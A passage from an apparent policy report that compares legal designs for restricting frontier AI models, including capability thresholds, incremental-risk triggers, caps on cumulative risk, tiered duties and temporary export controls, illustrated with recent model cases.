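Anthropic's proposal would put the heaviest burden on the government. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it to lawmakers. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would need its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring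 to the department or the evaluator.

The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the department would first have to prove a catastrophic risk, and the judge would hear about that harm then. But in a close case, the draft's instruction to weigh only the harm of blocking the model could decide the outcome.

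The draft's blocking test concerns risk, but weighing costs would invite a comparison with other tools. A hospital that lost access to a model could argue that the order hurt its defences while criminals switched to Kimi. If this procedure had applied in June, Anthropic could have put its tests of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 before a judge, and Lutnick would have needed evidence about the underlying model to answer them. The export law he used required neither a judge's approval nor such a comparison.

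The disadvantage is delay, because a contested hearing with technical witnesses could take weeks, whereas Lutnick acted within about a day. If the hearing begins after an open-weight model is released, it is too late to keep the weights from spreading.

Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads it as a company's attempt to protect itself from a hostile administration. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

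## Rules that combine the two triggers

The bills before Congress mostly leave the choice of trigger to officials, but a law could use both. It could use a capability trigger to decide which models an agency examines and an incremental-risk trigger to decide which ones it restricts, or it could start with one and switch to the other after a set time. Most of the five designs below have a partial precedent in company policy, export law or a recent proposal.

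### Review on capability, restriction on added risk

In a two-stage rule, an agency publishes a list of sensitive capabilities with a threshold for each. A model that reaches a threshold goes to review but stays on sale. Reviewers compare the model with the tools adversaries would still have without it, and officials may restrict it only if it adds materially to those tools.

AI companies already assess models in two stages. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds" from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds". A model crosses an enabling threshold when it has an ability that could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. In a scenario about biological weapons, Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology. The company then uses the acceptable threshold to decide whether it can release the model or train it further, based on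 the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are expected to work and how well society could withstand misuse.

This second stage is an incremental test only if the company compares its model with what is currently available, and some companies instead compare it with what was available on a fixed date. The burden of proof also differs, because a company is supposed to hold a model back until it finds the remaining risk acceptable, whereas under the two-stage state rule the model stays available until officials show that it adds risk.

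The Washington think tank Atlantic Council's article *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes something similar for the US government. The Commerce Department would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and a separate severity threshold to distinguish a fixable bug from a national emergency. CAISI would do the reviews, and BIS, the export-control bureau, could restrict a model only if CAISI had issued a written finding. The government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a widely used model. The proposal does not require a comparison with other tools, so that part of the two-stage rule is this report's addition.

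A literal requirement of "ongoing" harm would be too strict for biological weapons, because officials would have to wait until an attack had begun. Requiring a finding of expected harm instead would avoid this.

The main weakness of a two-stage rule is the time between the stages. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and attackers could use a hosted model throughout such a review. Open weights cannot be recalled once they are published, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to submit it for review before publishing them. Developers might also tell the government less if their disclosures could lead to a restriction. The Atlantic Council therefore wants review thresholds that do not depend on voluntary disclosures.

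### A restriction that lapses when open-weight models catch up

Officials could instead restrict every model that reaches a capability threshold and free it once an equally able open-weight model appears. Let O(k) stand for the level of the best open-weight model on capability k. Officials then restrict model m as long as

L(m, k) ≥ T(k) and L(m, k) > O(k) for at least one capability k on the list.

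This rule resembles an incremental-risk trigger with open-weight models as the baseline, except that any lead over them is enough to keep a model under control. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. With a threshold of 155, the rule would have lifted control of GPT-5.4, which scored 157, but not of GPT-5.5, which was two points ahead of GLM-5.3. An incremental-risk trigger that required a four-point lead would have lifted control of both.

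The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 started from a compute threshold but contained an exemption of this kind for closed models less powerful than one that was free to download. BIS reasoned that anyone wanting a model for hostile purposes would have no incentive to divert a closed one if they could download a stronger one. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and the Department of Energy were to determine which closed models were less powerful. Companies could also classify their own models using official guidance. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that exporters who found this comparison difficult could ask BIS for a classification.

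Under the method, officials were to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one on general benchmarks, and closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. The flaw was that if officials based the estimate on how the open-weight model's developer had trained it, a company with better algorithms could train a stronger model with fewer operations and still be exempt. BIS acknowledged in the same document that developers of closed models had such algorithmic advantages.

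A government could avoid this by testing each listed capability directly, but someone would still have to declare when open-weight models had caught up. Estimates of that date for Mythos Preview differed by months. The rule would also lift the restriction on a model as soon as any developer, however careless, published an equally capable open-weight model. That is reasonable if the restriction has become useless, but equal test scores don't show that the open-weight model is as cheap or reliable to use in an attack.

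### A fixed baseline or a cap on the total increase

An incremental-risk trigger with a moving baseline can let a large increase through in small steps, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". One remedy is to compare every model with the tools of a fixed date. Another, which is this author's own formulation, is to keep the moving baseline and add a limit on the total. Let A₀ stand for the tools adversaries had when the rule began, A for the tools they have now, and D for the largest total increase officials will accept. Officials then restrict a model if it meets the ordinary trigger, or if it adds measurable risk and

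R(A with m) − R(A₀) ≥ D

In the earlier example, ten models each add one percentage point to an attack's 2% success rate. A cap of five points on the total increase would stop the fifth model, which would bring the rate to 7%. The cap should be an absolute amount of harm because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

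Some researchers would exclude many existing models from the baseline for a different reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each model with every other available one is a slippery slope, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread and can cause significant harm. It suggests that developers compare their models with standard tools such as internet search, and look at least for "substantial" increases, meaning anything greater than detectable. This stops developers from using one bad model to excuse another, but it also excludes tools that adversaries have.

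A cap reflects adversaries' current tools more accurately, but it can be unfair to developers. The company whose model brings total risk to the cap faces restrictions, even though several others contributed to the increase. If foreign open-weight models used up the whole allowance, officials would have to restrict any American model that added even slightly to the risk. Risk can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, the total might reach the cap without any new model.

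*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) spreads the burden more evenly. It borrows from Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold capital against losses, and proposes requirements for the leading labs that tighten when capabilities surge across the sector and relax when progress slows. The proposed trigger is an index of how fast capabilities are rising, supplemented by dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks for AI agents. Developers would find it harder to time releases around a moving threshold than a fixed one. But because the index measures speed, ten small steps spread over several slow years might never raise it enough to tighten the requirements, whereas a cap on their total would still catch them.

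### Light duties for capability, heavy ones for added risk

A fourth design imposes stricter controls when the evidence of risk is stronger. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold must notify the government and allow testing. Officials can delay or ban the model only if they find that it adds materially to what adversaries can do.

Two proposals from 2026 also vary the response with the risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sets duties for open-weight releases by comparing them with the best closed models. Releases that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Those at the same level get standard tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below it get only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

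However, the closed frontier is a poor baseline for deciding on a ban. An open-weight model that only matched the best hosted one would make the same abilities permanently available to everyone, without the hosted model's safeguards. It would also be about six or seven months ahead at hacking of anything people could otherwise download. Such a release could add a great deal of risk and still get only the middle level of scrutiny.

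The American Enterprise Institute's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* proposes a "response ladder" that sets an action in advance for each severity level. The ladder would build on the scoring system that Anthropic drafted with other companies. That system grades only jailbreaks, so models would need a separate score. Using capability to trigger notice and testing, and incremental risk to trigger bans, is this author's own combination of the two ideas.

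The design restricts few releases but collects information on many. In the 24-month example with equal models, all 32 developers' releases would require notice and testing, but officials would restrict only 12. The design's weakness is that light duties can become heavy in practice. For example, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days after a formally voluntary request. Letting developers release a model once a testing deadline passes would limit this burden. But if the tests on a dangerous open-weight model missed the deadline, the developer could release it, and the release could not be undone.

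### A temporary restriction that officials must justify or lift

The last design gives the government time to compare models without letting it postpone the comparison indefinitely:

1. Testers find that a model has reached a published capability threshold.
2. Officials restrict it at once, for a fixed period such as 30 days.
3. Testers compare it with the tools adversaries would still have.
4. At the end of the period, officials show that the model adds material risk, or the restriction lapses.

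US export law already has a temporary category that could be used for the first half of this procedure. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created the 0Y521 series for items that warrant control but have no entry on the control list. An item qualifies if it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or if foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. While an item is in the series, the government seeks agreement with other countries, works out a longer-term control or decides that none is needed. BIS publishes a table with a lapse date for each item. For example, an epoxy designed to hide components from X-ray imaging entered the series on 16 November 2015 with a lapse date of 16 November 2016.

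Mayer Brown suggested using the 0Y521 series, a temporary category, to publish technical parameters for AI models of concern. Published parameters would clearly improve on a letter to one company. They would not settle whether remote access to a model is an export, and the control would still need a comparison added to it.

The government can currently keep a control in the series without showing added risk. A listing lasts a year, and BIS may extend it for two further one-year periods if the United States has proposed a control to the relevant international group (BIS 2022). If the listing expires before the item moves to another entry, the item leaves the control list but remains subject to the export regulations (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended*). When BIS created the series, the law firm Arent Fox objected in *BIS Publishes Final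 Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* that a "temporary" control could last three years, that companies had no formal right of appeal and that the role of foreign substitutes was unclear.

Even one year is too long for hacking abilities, since an open-weight model with equal abilities would probably appear within that time. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence, and that the written finding reach congressional committees within 48 hours. Neither Mayer Brown nor the Atlantic Council makes renewal depend on incremental risk, so that condition is this author's own.

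Thirty days should be enough to compare hacking skills, given how quickly CAISI and its British counterpart have worked. It is too short for a biology trial like the one with 153 novices, which lasted eight weeks, not counting the analysis. For biology, officials would have to rely on expert judgement and written tests, accept a longer period, or lift restrictions for lack of evidence. They might also renew an order repeatedly on slight new evidence, so someone outside the agency should decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

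The delay would affect every model above the threshold. In the 24-month example with equal models, an ordinary incremental-risk trigger produced 48 model-months of control. A temporary restriction would add at most one month for each of the 20 later models, bringing the total to at most 68, compared with 432 under a pure capability trigger. An agency with current scores on file could clear most of the later models within days.

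### Five cases

The table applies the designs to five cases that are difficult for one trigger or the other. Except in the last row, it assumes that the models are hosted and reach the capability threshold. Officials measure capability on the underlying model and added risk on the product as sold. They include the cost of an attack when they estimate risk.

| Case | Two stages | Lapse on an open-weight match | Fixed baseline or cap | Light and heavy duties | Temporary restriction |
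|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to an open-weight model | Review only | Free | Restricted under a fixed baseline, free under a cap | Notice and tests | Up to 30 days |
| Strong, behind good safeguards | Review only | Restricted until open-weight models catch up | Free | Notice and tests | Up to 30 days |
| Makes an old attack much cheaper | Restricted after review | Free if an open-weight model has the ability | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted, then kept so |
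| Tenth small step | Review only | Restricted if ahead of open-weight models | Restricted | Notice and tests | Up to 30 days |
| Dangerous ability on no list | Missed | Missed | Restricted once noticed | Restricted once noticed | Missed |

For a model that merely matches an open-weight one, the lapse rule is the least burdensome, provided officials recognise the match promptly. A two-stage rule also leaves the model on sale but requires the agency to review it. A fixed baseline does worst, because it can keep restricting the model for years even though adversaries have an equivalent.

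A product like Fable 5 fares better under two stages or light duties, since both let the public use it while its safeguards hold. But under both, attackers could exploit a universal jailbreak until the developer or the government responded. The lapse rule avoids that risk but would keep such a product off the market for months, however good its safeguards.

All the designs except the lapse rule can deal with a model that makes an old attack much cheaper, but only if the agency tracks what particular attacks cost with existing tools. The lapse rule could do the same if officials declared a match only when the open-weight model was about as cheap and reliable to use as the controlled one.

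A cap is the most direct way to stop the tenth small step, and it would probably have stopped an earlier one. The lapse rule has no minimum lead, so it can also restrict the tenth step, but the restriction on each step ends once an open-weight model has matched it. Light duties would not stop the model, but they would give officials a record of each increase. That record would help with the problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

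Only a rule that lets officials act on incremental risk alone can reach a dangerous ability that nobody has listed. Officials would get no warning from the light duties, because the developer would have had no reason to notify anyone, but they could still impose a ban once they learned of the danger. Developers would find such a rule less predictable, since they cannot test in advance for a danger the government has not named. The other designs could also cover unlisted abilities if they included a reserve power to act on incremental risk alone. Officials could use that power for 30 days if they made a written finding, and would have to add the ability to the public list if they wanted later models reviewed for it.
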